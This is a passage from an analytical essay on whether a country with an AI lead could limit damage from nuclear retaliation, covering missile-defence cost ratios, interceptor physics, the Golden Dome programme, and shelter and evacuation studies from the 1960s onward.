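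Kent later wrote that the published ratios, 0.8 for 70 percent survival and 1.7 for 90 percent, were too low because they relied on the official rouble-dollar exchange rate. The corrected figures were about 2 and probably 6, and he says McNamara's briefing used those. His explanation does not quite fit the September study, which had already priced Soviet weapons as if American companies had made them. The exact ratios are therefore uncertain, but in every version the cost rises steeply as the defender tries to save more people.

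### McNamara's case against a nationwide defence

McNamara told Kent that this was a race the United States would probably lose and should avoid. Even if 70 percent of Americans survived, critics would point out that more than 60 million had died. He proposed negotiating a treaty to restrict nationwide defences, which might then allow limits on offensive weapons too. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such a treaty in 1972.

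His 1966 memorandum on NIKE-X gave figures to support the same argument. Both proposed systems would cover the whole country with long-range interceptors. The smaller would also defend 25 cities with short-range interceptors, and the larger would defend 50. If the United States struck first in 1976 and the Soviet Union retaliated, about 80 million Americans would die without a new defence. The smaller system would cut that to 15 million and the larger to 5 million, provided the Soviet Union did nothing to counter them. But if it added 200 mobile missiles to overcome the smaller system, or 650 to overcome the larger, the death tolls would rise to 75 million and 70 million respectively.

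What that response would cost depended on how many Americans Soviet leaders thought they had to threaten:

| American deaths Moscow thinks it needs to threaten | American defence spending that $1 of Soviet spending cancels |
|---|---|
| 22 million | $4.00 |
| 33 million | $2.00 |
| 44 million | $1.00 |
| 55 million | $0.80 |
| 66 million | $0.60 |

So the cost-exchange ratio depends on how much damage the rival thinks is unacceptable, as well as on technology. A rival that wants to kill a quarter of the population must overcome most of the defence, while one that is content to destroy a few cities needs only a few warheads to get through, and can cheaply restore that number if the defence improves. McNamara was sure Moscow would pay whatever was necessary, so he expected deployment to raise both countries' spending without making either safer.

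He was more hopeful about defending against China, which then had no long-range missiles. A light system costing $3.3 billion might prevent all deaths in an attack by 25 Chinese missiles, which would otherwise kill 4 percent of Americans. In an attack by 100 missiles, it might reduce deaths from 10 percent of Americans to between 2 and 6 percent. He saw no hurry, since the United States could build the system faster than China could build the missiles.

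### The argument over China

China's nuclear force remained small for decades, so the United States continued to hope it could limit damage from it. Talmadge (2019), writing for the Brookings Institution, observes that Washington has long resisted accepting that it and China are mutually vulnerable. China's improvements to its force seemed designed to help its weapons survive an attack, but they worried American officials because they would make it harder to limit damage in an all-out war.

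Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, argued that the United States should stop trying to preserve its ability to limit damage. They thought preserving it was technologically infeasible, partly because China could defeat the surveillance systems used to find its mobile missiles. They also thought it would add nothing to American deterrence, while increasing tension and the risk of nuclear escalation in a crisis.

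In a policy brief based on the article, Glaser wrote that a modest capability would bring little benefit, since the United States could meet its most important commitments in the region without one. The risks included a greater chance of an accidental or unauthorised Chinese launch. Harvard's Belfer Center, which published a version of the brief, notes that keeping the capability would require heavy investment in surveillance and possibly in missile defences. Existing American forces could already carry out limited nuclear strikes to deter a conventional war and full retaliation to deter a nuclear one.

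*Correspondence* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2017) continued the debate in the same journal, *International Security*, with two replies and a response. In one reply, Green and Long thought that in a long arms race damage limitation was "far more technically plausible" than Glaser and Fetter had concluded, and that it could make a vital contribution to American strategy. Matthew Kroenig of Georgetown University wrote the other reply.

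This disagreement is about whether searching improves faster than hiding, and what each costs. AI might help the searchers, but China also has many more weapons to hide than it had in 2016. Both sides were considering an ordinary American lead, in which China could eventually copy or counter each new system. The case for AI depends on a lead large enough to change what searching and hiding cost.

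### Could AI reverse the ratio?

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI does most of the engineering and the interceptor's price falls to $100,000 while the missile's stays the same, the defender has the advantage. These round numbers are illustrative, but Pimpale also makes estimates for real hardware.

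One of America's existing long-range interceptors costs about $70 million. Pimpale thinks that a company like SpaceX could make it for a quarter of that without any help from AI, and that AI could bring the price down to about $3 million. He also imagines 100,000 interceptors in orbit, ready to hit missiles during launch, for about $20 billion. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, so it could easily afford them at that price. His estimate depends on large reductions in two prices:

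| | Pimpale's assumption | Price without those reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, per kilogram | $100 | $1,600, on today's Falcon 9 rocket |
| Each 1,000 kg interceptor | $100,000 | $0.88–1.47 million, from a 1988 estimate adjusted for inflation |
| 100,000 interceptors in orbit | $20 billion | About $250–310 billion |

The United States could probably afford even the higher total over several years. The larger difficulty is that most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the world when a missile was launched. Pimpale assumes that 10,000 are needed to have one in position against a single launch, and 100,000 against ten missiles launched together from one place. At his prices, each missile added to such a salvo would cost the defender $2 billion, far more than a missile costs to build. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a submarine takes about a minute between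 launches and new interceptors move into range in that time. But the cost ratio is so unfavourable that the system makes sense only if a first strike has already destroyed nearly all of the opponent's missiles, which is how Pimpale proposes to use it.

### Which costs would fall

Pimpale supports his forecast with the financial accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spent 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on management, sales and legal work, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on production, which includes welding, assembly, materials, launch operations and some engineering.

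If AI did all the research and office work for nothing, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. The interceptor that SpaceX might build for $17.5 million without AI would then cost roughly $5 million to $9 million. Reaching $3 million would also require cheaper parts and assembly. Pimpale reasonably argues that parts would get cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference is the cost of design and testing, spread over a small number of units.

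Volume alone would also lower the price in that example, since an order for 100,000 star trackers would spread the design cost very thinly even if people did the design work. For a defence on the scale Pimpale proposes, the price of one more interceptor depends mainly on materials, factory work and launch. Robots might make the factory work cheaper, but his forecast does not rely on them.

Some costs would hardly change. Pimpale estimates that an interceptor silo costs $21 million, mostly for construction labour and materials, so a $3 million interceptor in its own silo would cost $24 million. He suggests grouping interceptors to share the expense. Putting 100,000 tonnes of interceptors into orbit would take 1,000 flights of a rocket with a 100-tonne payload.

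Testing would also take time. Of the first six flights of Sprint, the short-range interceptor in NIKE-X, one succeeded, two partly succeeded and three failed, apparently for different reasons. Better design would prevent some faults, but engineers would still have to fly the missiles to find the rest. Pimpale expects factories and launch schedules to determine the pace of construction, and allows three to five years for it.

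### The rival's costs fall too

Pimpale assumes that the leader's costs fall while the rival's stay the same. If both fall, the cost ratio improves only to the extent that the leader's costs fall by a larger factor. If the ratio starts at 10 to 1 and the leader's costs fall to a tenth while the rival's fall to a fifth, the ratio is still 5 to 1. To break even from 10 to 1, the leader has to cut its costs by a factor ten times as large as the rival's.

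The rival may not need the best AI to cut its costs. Pimpale expects Russia to rely on open models several years behind the leaders. But he also estimates that America leads China by seven months, and several Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. If that continued, Russia could automate much of its engineering without an AI industry of its own. The leader could still be keeping much stronger models secret, but the rival could build more copies of missiles it has already designed, which would leave it with less engineering to pay for.

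Decoys are cheaper still. In 1991 Kent worked through an attack by 1,000 American warheads on 1,000 Soviet targets, defended by 200 interceptors that each had a 70 percent chance of success. Without decoys, the interceptors saved 14 percent of the targets' value. Replacing 20 warheads with 400 lightweight decoys, perhaps metal-coated balloons, cut that to 11 percent. But if the defenders could recognise the real warheads and predict where each would land, they could protect the most valuable targets first and save 32 percent with the same 200 interceptors.

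AI could therefore help a defence more by improving its sensors than by making its interceptors cheaper. Pimpale proposes telling decoys from warheads by nudging objects in space with lasers, which would move a light decoy but not a heavy warhead. The rival could respond by making some decoys heavier, but each would then take up room that a warhead could have used. Interceptors that hit missiles during launch don't need to tell the two apart, because the decoys are still on board.

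A much richer leader could also accept a bad spending ratio. The United States has about 15 times Russia's economic output, so it could spend six dollars for every Russian dollar and still give up a smaller share of its income. The United States has no such advantage over China. Kent's rough six-to-one ratio was for saving 90 percent of the population. Losing the other 10 percent today would mean more than 30 million American deaths. A government that wanted far fewer deaths from the same attack would face an even worse ratio.

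## Defence against missiles, aircraft and cruise missiles

Premise 1, that defences stop most of the residual retaliation, requires a high interception rate (k in the damage formula). This rate depends on whether a warhead is carried by a ballistic missile, cruise missile, aircraft or torpedo, because a defence that works against one of these may be useless against the others.

### The three phases of a missile's flight

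A ballistic missile's flight has three phases: boost, when its engines burn for a few minutes; midcourse, when it coasts through space; and terminal, when its warheads fall on their targets. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines the problems of interception in each phase and assesses whether the United States could stop one North Korean intercontinental missile, or ten fired in quick succession.

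The boost phase lasts three to five minutes. Satellites can detect the bright exhaust, and the missile still carries all its warheads and decoys, so one hit can stop them all. But satellites need 30 to 45 seconds to detect the launch, and computers need another 15 to 20 to work out where the missile is going, which leaves little time to intercept it. An interceptor on land, at sea or in the air must usually start within about 500 km of the point where it will meet the missile. North Korea is small and has sea on two sides, but the study found no safe position from which to protect Boston against its Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel missile that burns for about 170 seconds. Russia and China can launch from much further inland, so boost-phase interceptors would have to be in space to reach most of their land-based missiles.

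The midcourse phase of a flight from North Korea lasts 20 to 30 minutes, but the defender has to find a warhead only about a metre long in a cloud of debris and decoys. Because there is no air to slow them, a metal-coated balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. The attacker can make balloons that look like the warhead, hide the warhead inside a balloon, or give every object a different shape and temperature so that none stands out. The infrared sensor on the kill vehicle, the part of an American interceptor that hits the target, first detects these objects as points of light about a minute before impact. It cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

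Multiple warheads make midcourse defence much harder. Suppose ten missiles each release four warheads and 20 convincing balloons. A boost-phase defence would have ten targets, while a midcourse defence would have 240. American planners would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, so they would need at least 960.

The attacker can also blind the defence's radars, as McNamara feared in 1966. A one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 km wide. The defence's long-range tracking radars could not follow objects inside or behind it. Higher-frequency radars might still track them but would have more trouble telling warheads from decoys. A warhead can be built to explode when an interceptor approaches, so even a successful interception might help the warheads behind it get through.

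The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, about 100 km up, and lasts less than a minute. Air resistance strips away light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors must be very close to what they protect, so each interceptor site covers a single city or base. Terminal defence therefore suits a capital better than an economy spread over thousands of locations.

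### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of reach

A space-based interceptor has to orbit low to reach a missile during boost. At that altitude it circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so it cannot stay above one place.

The American Physical Society study gives enough detail to see how this determines the number of satellites needed. It assumes interceptors that reach 4 km per second. Against the Hwasong-15, a slower-burning liquid-fuel missile, an interceptor could leave its satellite 65 seconds after launch and would have to hit the missile within the next 220 seconds. That gives it a reach of about 1,000 km, or a circle of 3.1 million square kilometres. Satellites that orbit between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south pass over about 360 million square kilometres, so fewer than one in a hundred is within reach at any moment. About 115 satellites would put an average of one in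 reach, but often there would be none. The study estimates that at least 400 are needed to guarantee one at all times.

A solid-fuel missile such as the Hwasong-18 leaves an interceptor only 120 seconds to reach it. The interceptor spends about 40 of those seconds accelerating, which cuts its reach by roughly half and the area it covers to a quarter, so the defender needs four times as many interceptors. Allowing 30 seconds for someone to decide whether to fire reduces the reach further.

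| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire at once | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel | 400 | 500 |
| 10 liquid-fuel | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuel | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures assume that every interceptor works and that Alaska and the northern states are left undefended. The orbits would also not cover Russia's present launch sites, which are too far north.

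Fresh satellites come into range within about 200 seconds, so the size of the constellation depends on how many missiles are launched from one region in that time. Silos a few kilometres apart are separate targets for a first strike, but the same few satellites must intercept all their missiles. A submarine launching one missile a minute would fire three or four in 200 seconds. If they burned as quickly as the Hwasong-18, stopping four would take about 6,400 interceptors.

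The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides nonpartisan analysis to the US Congress, made its own estimate in May 2026, quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*. CBO assumed two shots at each of ten missiles, which requires 20 interceptors within reach and 7,800 in orbit. At an altitude of 300 to 500 km, thin air drags satellites down in about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000.

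CBO put the average cost at $22 million per satellite. Launch accounts for less than 5 percent of the total, so cheaper rockets alone would save little. Pimpale's much more optimistic estimate allows only about $200,000 per interceptor, including launch. To afford a space layer on the scale he proposes, the AI leader would have to make the satellites far cheaper, eliminating most of that hundredfold difference. It would also have to protect them, since a rival with anti-satellite weapons could try to open a gap above its launch sites just before firing.

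### Aircraft and cruise missiles

A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that flies close to the ground, far below the reach of interceptors built to hit warheads in space. Most fly no faster than an airliner. In Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense*, a study from 2021, analysts concluded that existing technology could shoot them down. The difficulty is detecting them in time, because the curve of the Earth hides low objects from radar. The greatest distance at which a radar can detect a target is roughly

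d = 4.1 × (√a + √b)

where d is in kilometres, and a and b are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. A radar on a 30-metre mast can detect a missile flying at 90 metres from about 60 km away. At 850 km per hour, the missile covers that distance in a little over four minutes. A radar on a drone 18,000 metres up can detect the same missile from about 590 km, which gives some 40 minutes' warning.

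The contiguous United States has very long coasts and land borders. Breaking Defense's *Costs of cruise missile defense may top benefits, suggests CBO* (2021) lists five ways to maintain an unbroken radar perimeter against a missile at that height. The country could build 150 ground radars or 50 sites with tethered balloons, or buy 124 radar planes to keep 31 in the air, 64 high-altitude drones to keep 23 in the air, or 78 radar satellites.

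With fighters and surface-to-air missiles added, the cheapest designs would cost $75 billion to $180 billion over 20 years and the most expensive $466 billion, according to Sherman (2021), *CBO says homeland cruise missile defense system 'feasible but expensive'*. Covering Alaska, Hawaii and the overseas territories would cost extra in CBO's designs. A year later the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed a system that would cost $32.7 billion to acquire, Inside Defense reported, but it was meant to stop attacks below the nuclear threshold.

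A rich country could afford any of these, but some attacks would still get through. A missile launched from a ship near the coast, or from just across the Mexican or Canadian border, might arrive before the defence could respond. A rival could also send many missiles at one place to overwhelm the defences there. American airspace is full of civilian planes, so operators have to identify a target before they shoot at it, and they have only minutes to do it. AI could help a lot with identification by tracking every flight and picking out the few that do not match a known aircraft.

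Bombers are larger than cruise missiles and usually fly higher, so radars can detect them from further away, although stealth reduces the distance. A bomber can release its cruise missiles from well outside the perimeter, so fighters need to find it far out to sea or over the Arctic. A surprise attack would destroy many bombers on the ground, because countries keep them at low readiness in peacetime.

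In April 2024, Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. According to the American Physical Society, all the drones and cruise missiles either failed or were shot down. About half the ballistic missiles failed on their own, and the defenders stopped 60 to 80 percent of the others. Iran had given warning, several countries helped Israel, and the ballistic missiles were much slower than intercontinental ones. Even allowing for these advantages, the AI leader could probably stop aircraft and cruise missiles that have to cross a long, well-watched approach more reliably than any other part of the residual retaliation.

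### American defences in late 2026

The United States has one system built to protect its mainland from intercontinental missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, with 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. In tests between 1999 and early 2025, the interceptors hit their targets 11 times out of 20, under favourable conditions. The Pentagon timed the successful tests so that the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. Only two of the 20 tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and none involved several missiles at once. As of 2021, none had included realistic decoys.

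If each interceptor had a 55 percent chance of success in war and misses were independent, four of them would stop a warhead 96 percent of the time. With four fired at each object, the 44 interceptors could engage 11 objects. If one convincing balloon accompanied each warhead, only five or six of those objects would be warheads. The American Physical Society study concluded that at no point in the following 15 years could the system be relied on against more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles.

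The Pentagon plans to add 21 newly designed interceptors. Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, reported in August that the new model had passed two important tests after motor problems delayed it by 18 months.

Golden Dome is a much more ambitious programme. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks from any country, including Russia and China. In May he promised to have it working before his term ended, at a cost of $175 billion, as Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle* recounts.

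The plan has since become more modest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), Golden Dome's director, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that the priority was defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", where decapitation means a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The Pentagon intends to link existing sensors and weapons into one system by 2028 and to add newer technology, such as lasers, by 2035.

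Most of the new hardware is at an early stage. Twelve companies working on space-based interceptors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The programme's first large trials tested software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Guetlein's deputy says the command system "passed with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that the programme has released few details.

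Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with space-based interceptors accounting for 60 percent. Its analysts worked from the order because the Pentagon refused to brief them on the actual design. The official plan may be smaller, or other military budgets may cover part of it.

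Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025. The Pentagon requested about $17.5 billion for fiscal year 2027, nearly all of it through a special spending bill that the Senate majority leader has indicated is unlikely to pass. In November 2026 a Senate committee proposed about $9.8 billion through the normal budget instead, and asked for an independent cost estimate.

CBO warned that Russia or China could overwhelm even the $1.2 trillion system with a large attack. Retaliation after a first strike would be smaller and might be poorly coordinated, with surviving crews launching a few missiles at a time as orders reached them. That would suit a defence designed to handle ten missiles at once. But the AI leader could not count on poor coordination, since one surviving submarine can launch all its missiles together.

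### What AI could add and what limits it

AI would most clearly help by letting interceptors fire sooner. The American Physical Society study suggests that machine learning and better sensors might work out a missile's course faster, though it does not estimate by how much. By the geometry above, firing ten seconds earlier at a solid-fuel missile would reduce the number of orbiting interceptors needed by about a sixth. If the AI leader trusted software to fire without a 30-second human check, it could stop ten such missiles with 16,000 interceptors instead of 36,000, but it would run a greater risk of firing by mistake over a nuclear-armed country. Even with faster software, the interceptors would still have to reach each missile within its 170-second burn.

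Better sensing could also reduce the number of ground-based interceptors needed per target. If each interceptor had a 55 percent chance of success, and operators could fire one, see whether it had hit, and fire again only after a miss, they would use fewer than two per target on average. The 44 American interceptors could then engage about 25 objects instead of 11. The United States has never tested the system this way, and its sensors cannot yet reliably confirm that an interceptor has destroyed a warhead.

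Interceptor design has plenty of room for improvement. The Pentagon made seven major attempts in 15 years to fix its kill vehicles, and in 2019 it cancelled a redesign after the cost tripled. AI engineers could probably find many faults earlier and make the vehicles easier to mass-produce, but gravity and air resistance would still limit performance. Halving the booster's burn time on one proposed boost-phase interceptor would add only about 15 km to its reach, because the interceptor would meet more drag at low altitude.

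Telling warheads from decoys is the hardest problem, and the one where AI's contribution is hardest to predict. Software might combine radar and infrared measurements to detect small differences in how objects spin or cool. But it can use only the differences its sensors detect, and the attacker is trying to remove them. The software also needs examples to learn from. In past American tests with decoys, engineers made the decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor with the difference in advance. A rival would not make its decoys so distinct or reveal how they differ, and it can test some methods, such as enclosing a warhead in a balloon, indoors, where others can't observe them.

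Pimpale argues that the country with better AI will learn to defeat its opponent's countermeasures faster than the opponent can invent new ones, although he concedes that retaliation is usually easier to preserve than a defence. His argument is strongest for countermeasures that the leading country already knows about. It would have to work out how to counter a secret decoy during the attack, so AI that could steal the decoy's design from the rival's computers might be more useful than AI that could analyse the radar data.

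Nobody can rehearse the whole attack either, a problem the NIKE-X engineers also faced. Safety rules prevent the Pentagon from flying test missiles along the paths that real ones would take, and no country has exploded a nuclear weapon in space since 1962. The Pentagon's testing office found in 2021 that its simulations lagged behind realistic threats, and AI would have little data for checking how well those simulations represent many nuclear explosions in the sky.

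### Weapons that go around missile defences

A rival can also use weapons that missile defences were not built to stop. President Putin has presented several such weapons as answers to American missile defence. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could carry a warhead across an ocean to a coastal city. Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a nuclear engine, which gives it enough range to approach from almost any direction. In October 2025 Putin announced successful tests of both, but a successful test does not mean that Russia has reliable weapons ready in useful numbers.

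Both weapons could in principle be stopped. A perimeter built against ordinary cruise missiles could detect Burevestnik if it had no gaps. Stopping Poseidon would take underwater sensors and weapons near every important harbour, which would not protect against missiles. Poseidon cannot reach inland cities and is much slower than a missile, but slow retaliation can still deter.

Orbital bombardment sends a warhead partway around the Earth in a low orbit before bringing it down. The warhead can approach the United States from the south, while American interceptors and many of their radars are placed to meet missiles coming from the north. In 2021, China reportedly tested a system that put a manoeuvring glider on an orbital path. Peters (2025), in *A Missile Defense Review for the United States*, wrote that China and Russia were exploring such weapons. The Outer Space Treaty prohibits stationing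 nuclear weapons in orbit.

A rival might also smuggle a bomb into the AI leader's country before any war and leave it there. No government is publicly known to have done this. The bomb would be hard to maintain and control from abroad, and its discovery could start the war it was meant to prevent. But a government losing confidence in its missiles might take those risks anyway.

Even a few such weapons would limit what missile defence could achieve. Suppose that a rival has 40 surviving warheads, 36 on missiles and four on torpedoes. If the defence stops 99 percent of the missile warheads and nothing protects the harbours, an average of 0.36 would arrive by missile and four by torpedo, for a total of 4.36. That is more than the four that would arrive if defences stopped 90 percent of all 40. Perfect missile defence would reduce the total only to four, while adding a harbour defence that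 stopped half the torpedoes would reduce it to 2.36.

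## Shelters and evacuation

Premise 2 is that shelters cut deaths from the warheads that get through. In the damage formula, shelters raise s, the fraction of the harm that protection prevents. A nuclear explosion kills in several ways, and a shelter that works against one may do little against another.

| Hazard | How it kills | What protects against it |
|---|---|---|
| Blast | Collapses buildings and throws people and debris | Distance, or a very strong structure |
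| Heat and fire | The flash burns exposed skin and starts fires that can merge across a city | Cover from the flash, then breathable air while the city burns |
| Prompt radiation | Gamma rays and neutrons arrive within about a minute | Thick earth or concrete |
| Fallout | Radioactive dust, mostly from explosions near the ground, settles downwind | Earth or concrete overhead, and time |

Prompt radiation matters mainly to people in strong shelters close to a large explosion, since the blast would kill anyone there in an ordinary building. Fallout reaches much further than the other hazards. Romm (1966), in *Background of Civil Defense and Current Damage Limiting Studies*, estimated that the immediate effects of a five-megaton explosion at ground level would kill almost everyone within 5 km. Sixty percent of people between 5 and 8 km away would survive these effects, as would 95 percent of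 those between 8 and 11 km away. Dangerous fallout could stretch 560 km downwind. Romm, an official in the Pentagon's Office of Civil Defense, concluded that people needed fallout shelters everywhere, because nobody could predict the winds.

### Waiting for fallout to fade

A shelter's protection factor is the radiation dose outside divided by the dose inside. With a protection factor of 40, occupants receive a fortieth of the dose they would receive in the open.

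Fallout weakens quickly. Its dose rate falls about tenfold for each sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. Suppose the rate is 1,000 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) per hour one hour after the explosion. It falls to 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. Written as a formula, the rate after t hours is R × t^−1.2, where R is the rate at one hour. The total dose between times a and b is then

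5R × (a^−0.2 − b^−0.2)

In this example, someone who stood in the open from the first hour to the end of the second week would receive about 3,440 roentgens. Romm put the dose that kills half of healthy people at 450 roentgens.

| Protection factor | Dose over two weeks (roentgens) | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in the open) | 3,440 | Death |
| 2 (some shielding from buildings and hills) | 1,720 | Death |
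| 10 | 340 | Severe illness and some deaths |
| 40 | 86 | Perhaps mild illness |
| 100 | 34 | Probably no injury |

Nearly four-fifths of the dose comes in the first two days, but someone who left the shelter then and spent the next 12 days in the open would receive about another 743 roentgens, which would probably be fatal. Even after two weeks, people in such a heavily contaminated place would have to keep sleeping in the shelter or move somewhere cleaner.

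Many ordinary basements and the cores of large buildings already give a protection factor of 40 or more, so fallout protection is cheap. It would help much less if a rival exploded its warheads high above cities, because high bursts spread the blast over a wider area and produce little local fallout.

### The price of surviving the blast

Engineers measure blast by its overpressure, the rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). About 5 psi destroys most houses. A shelter's design overpressure is the most it is built to withstand.

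Very high pressures occur only close to the explosion, so stronger shelters greatly reduce the area where people die. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Annual Progress Report, Civil Defense Research Project* (1966), a ten-megaton warhead produces at least 10 psi over more than 260 square kilometres, but at least 100 psi over only about 18. The laboratory's engineers expected shelters built for 100 psi to cost less than ten times as much as those built for 10 psi.

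Brown (1964), in *The Design and Performance of "Optimum" Shelter Programs*, estimated the price of a place in dollars as

C = 50 + 20√P

where P is the design overpressure in psi. A 100-psi place would therefore cost $250. Brown, who worked at the Hudson Institute, a think tank that Herman Kahn had co-founded, also used a simple rule for deaths. A one-megaton warhead kills everyone within an area of 150/P square miles. In a city with 10,000 people per square mile, it would kill 300,000 people in buildings that fail at 5 psi, but only 15,000 if they were all in 100-psi shelters.

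That is a 95 percent reduction, provided everyone gets inside. If four such warheads arrived, deaths would fall from 1.2 million to 60,000. If a fifth of the population did not reach shelter in time, 288,000 would die. Strengthening the shelters to 300 psi would lower that only to 256,000, so beyond a certain strength, money is better spent on more entrances than on thicker walls.

Brown estimated that $20–40 billion, about $200–400 billion in today's money, would buy excellent blast protection for the 96 million people in the 213 largest American urban areas. With a $31.6 billion programme, the blast from a 9,000-megaton attack on those areas would kill about 20 million people. He assumed that everyone reached shelter, usually after hours or days of warning, and that fire and fallout killed nobody else.

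### American estimates and evacuation plans

In February 1965, US defence secretary Robert McNamara told Congress that a Soviet attack might kill about 140 million Americans, and that spending $25 billion on active and passive defence could reduce deaths to about 40 million. Brown (1965) quoted this testimony in *A New Look at the Design of Low-Budget Civil Defense Systems* and argued for doing much better.

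The lower figure seems to depend on a delayed Soviet attack on cities. In the Department of Defense's memorandum to Johnson two months earlier, a $30 billion programme would hold deaths to 41 million if that attack came only after the United States had struck Soviet forces, but to 78 million if it came at once. Fallout shelters alone, at $5.2 billion, would cut deaths from 163 million to 120 million in both cases.

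Romm broke down the number of lives saved in another set of estimates, which assumed an attack of more than 5,000 megatons aimed mainly at people. Without shelters, 144 million of 210 million Americans would die.

| Programme | Cost | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fallout shelters for everyone | $3.5 billion | Almost 50 million |
| Adding blast shelters in the 100 largest cities | $25 billion more | 25 million more |
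| Adding missile defences for 22 cities instead | $14–18 billion more | 28 million more |
| All three | Over $40 billion | 100 million |

These estimates assume that the missile defence works perfectly, that a tenth of the population never takes shelter, and that many others arrive late or come out too soon. The residual retaliation against an AI leader might be a hundred times smaller, in which case most of the country would escape blast and fallout, and shelters would matter most in the few cities where warheads arrived.

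Evacuation promised to save more people for much less money. Brown thought that even $100 million a year could pay for plans to evacuate the cities in a crisis and improvise fallout shelters in the countryside. The goal was to prevent all deaths, but he expected 4 to 15 million. His plan did not cover a surprise attack, and he saw little reason for an enemy to target the evacuees.

By the 1970s, American officials were planning "crisis relocation", partly because the Soviet Union had plans to evacuate its own cities. In *Strategic Considerations in Planning a Counterevacuation*, Chester, Cristy and Haaland (1975) proposed that Americans leave their cities if Soviet citizens left theirs. They thought that Americans, with their many cars, could empty most cities in a day, while the Soviet Union would need three days. They also thought families could dig good fallout shelters within 48 hours.

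The planners also foresaw problems after an evacuation. Rural residents might resist if they saw their food going to strangers, and lost production would put pressure on Washington within days. After one or two false alarms, they expected the public to ignore the next order to leave. The country was not ready to carry out such a plan either. CIA's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*, from the late 1970s, estimated that either crisis relocation or in-place fallout protection would take about a year of intensive preparation.

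### The dispute over Soviet civil defence

The Soviet programme had more than 100,000 full-time staff and assigned city dwellers to particular collective farms. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which reproduces a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the American argument over whether the programme would work.

In 1978 the CIA estimated that blast shelters could hold nearly all of some 110,000 Soviet leaders, but only 10 to 20 percent of the urban population. A worst-case attack could kill or injure well over 100 million people. A few days of evacuation and sheltering could cut these casualties by more than half, and a week could reduce them to the low tens of millions.

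T. K. Jones of Boeing was far more confident in Soviet civil defence than the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which thought it could do little against a major attack. The table below converts Boeing's percentages into numbers of people, using a Soviet population of about 260 million.

| Estimate | Assumption | Soviet deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 1977 | People walk away from cities for a day and dig no shelters | 27% (70 million) |
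| Boeing, 1977 | They walk for a day and dig shelters | 4% (10 million) |
| Boeing, 1977 | The full evacuation plan works and people build hasty shelters | 2% (5 million) |
| Arms control agency, 1978 | Evacuation works and the United States does not aim at evacuees | 25–35 million |
| Arms control agency, 1978 | The United States aims at evacuees | About 50 million |
| Arms control agency, 1978 | It also uses reserve weapons against them, exploded at ground level | 70–85 million |

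The two sides differed mainly over how people would behave. Jones's low figures depend on tens of millions of people digging adequate shelters, perhaps in frozen or muddy ground, while the agency assumed that one- to two-thirds of evacuees would have little fallout protection. The agency's highest figures also assume that the American government would try to kill as many civilians as possible. A rival with 40 warheads left could not cover a dispersed population as the United States could have, so evacuation would work better for an AI leader than it would have for the Soviet Union.

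### Switzerland and Finland

Switzerland has had a policy of shelter for everyone since 1963. According to Swiss Federalism's *New brochure on population shelters*, the country has about nine million places in some 370,000 shelters. That is more than one place per resident, although some districts have too few. The standard design, described in The Local's *‘Strong interest in shelters’* (2023), has reinforced concrete on every side, blast-resistant covers, an emergency exit and filtered ventilation. Each shelter should hold at least two weeks of food and water.

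Some Swiss shelters are over 40 years old, and their ventilation units and gas filters are wearing out. Swissinfo reported in 2023 that manufacturers no longer made ventilation units for the smallest private shelters, and that officials planned to phase those shelters out. Civil defence is also short of people, with 57,000 members at the start of 2025 against a target of 72,000, according to Bluewin's *From 2026, all conscripts up to the age of 40*.

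The war in Ukraine led the Swiss government to revise its plans. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Mise en œuvre du concept concernant les ouvrages de protection* (2025) sets out rules that, since January 2026, have required shelter places for more kinds of building work, including extensions and conversions. Owners must pay 1,400 francs (about $1,750) for each required place they do not build, a sum based on the extra cost of including a shelter in a building. The government will also spend about 220 million francs over 15 years to renovate command posts and other civil defence facilities.

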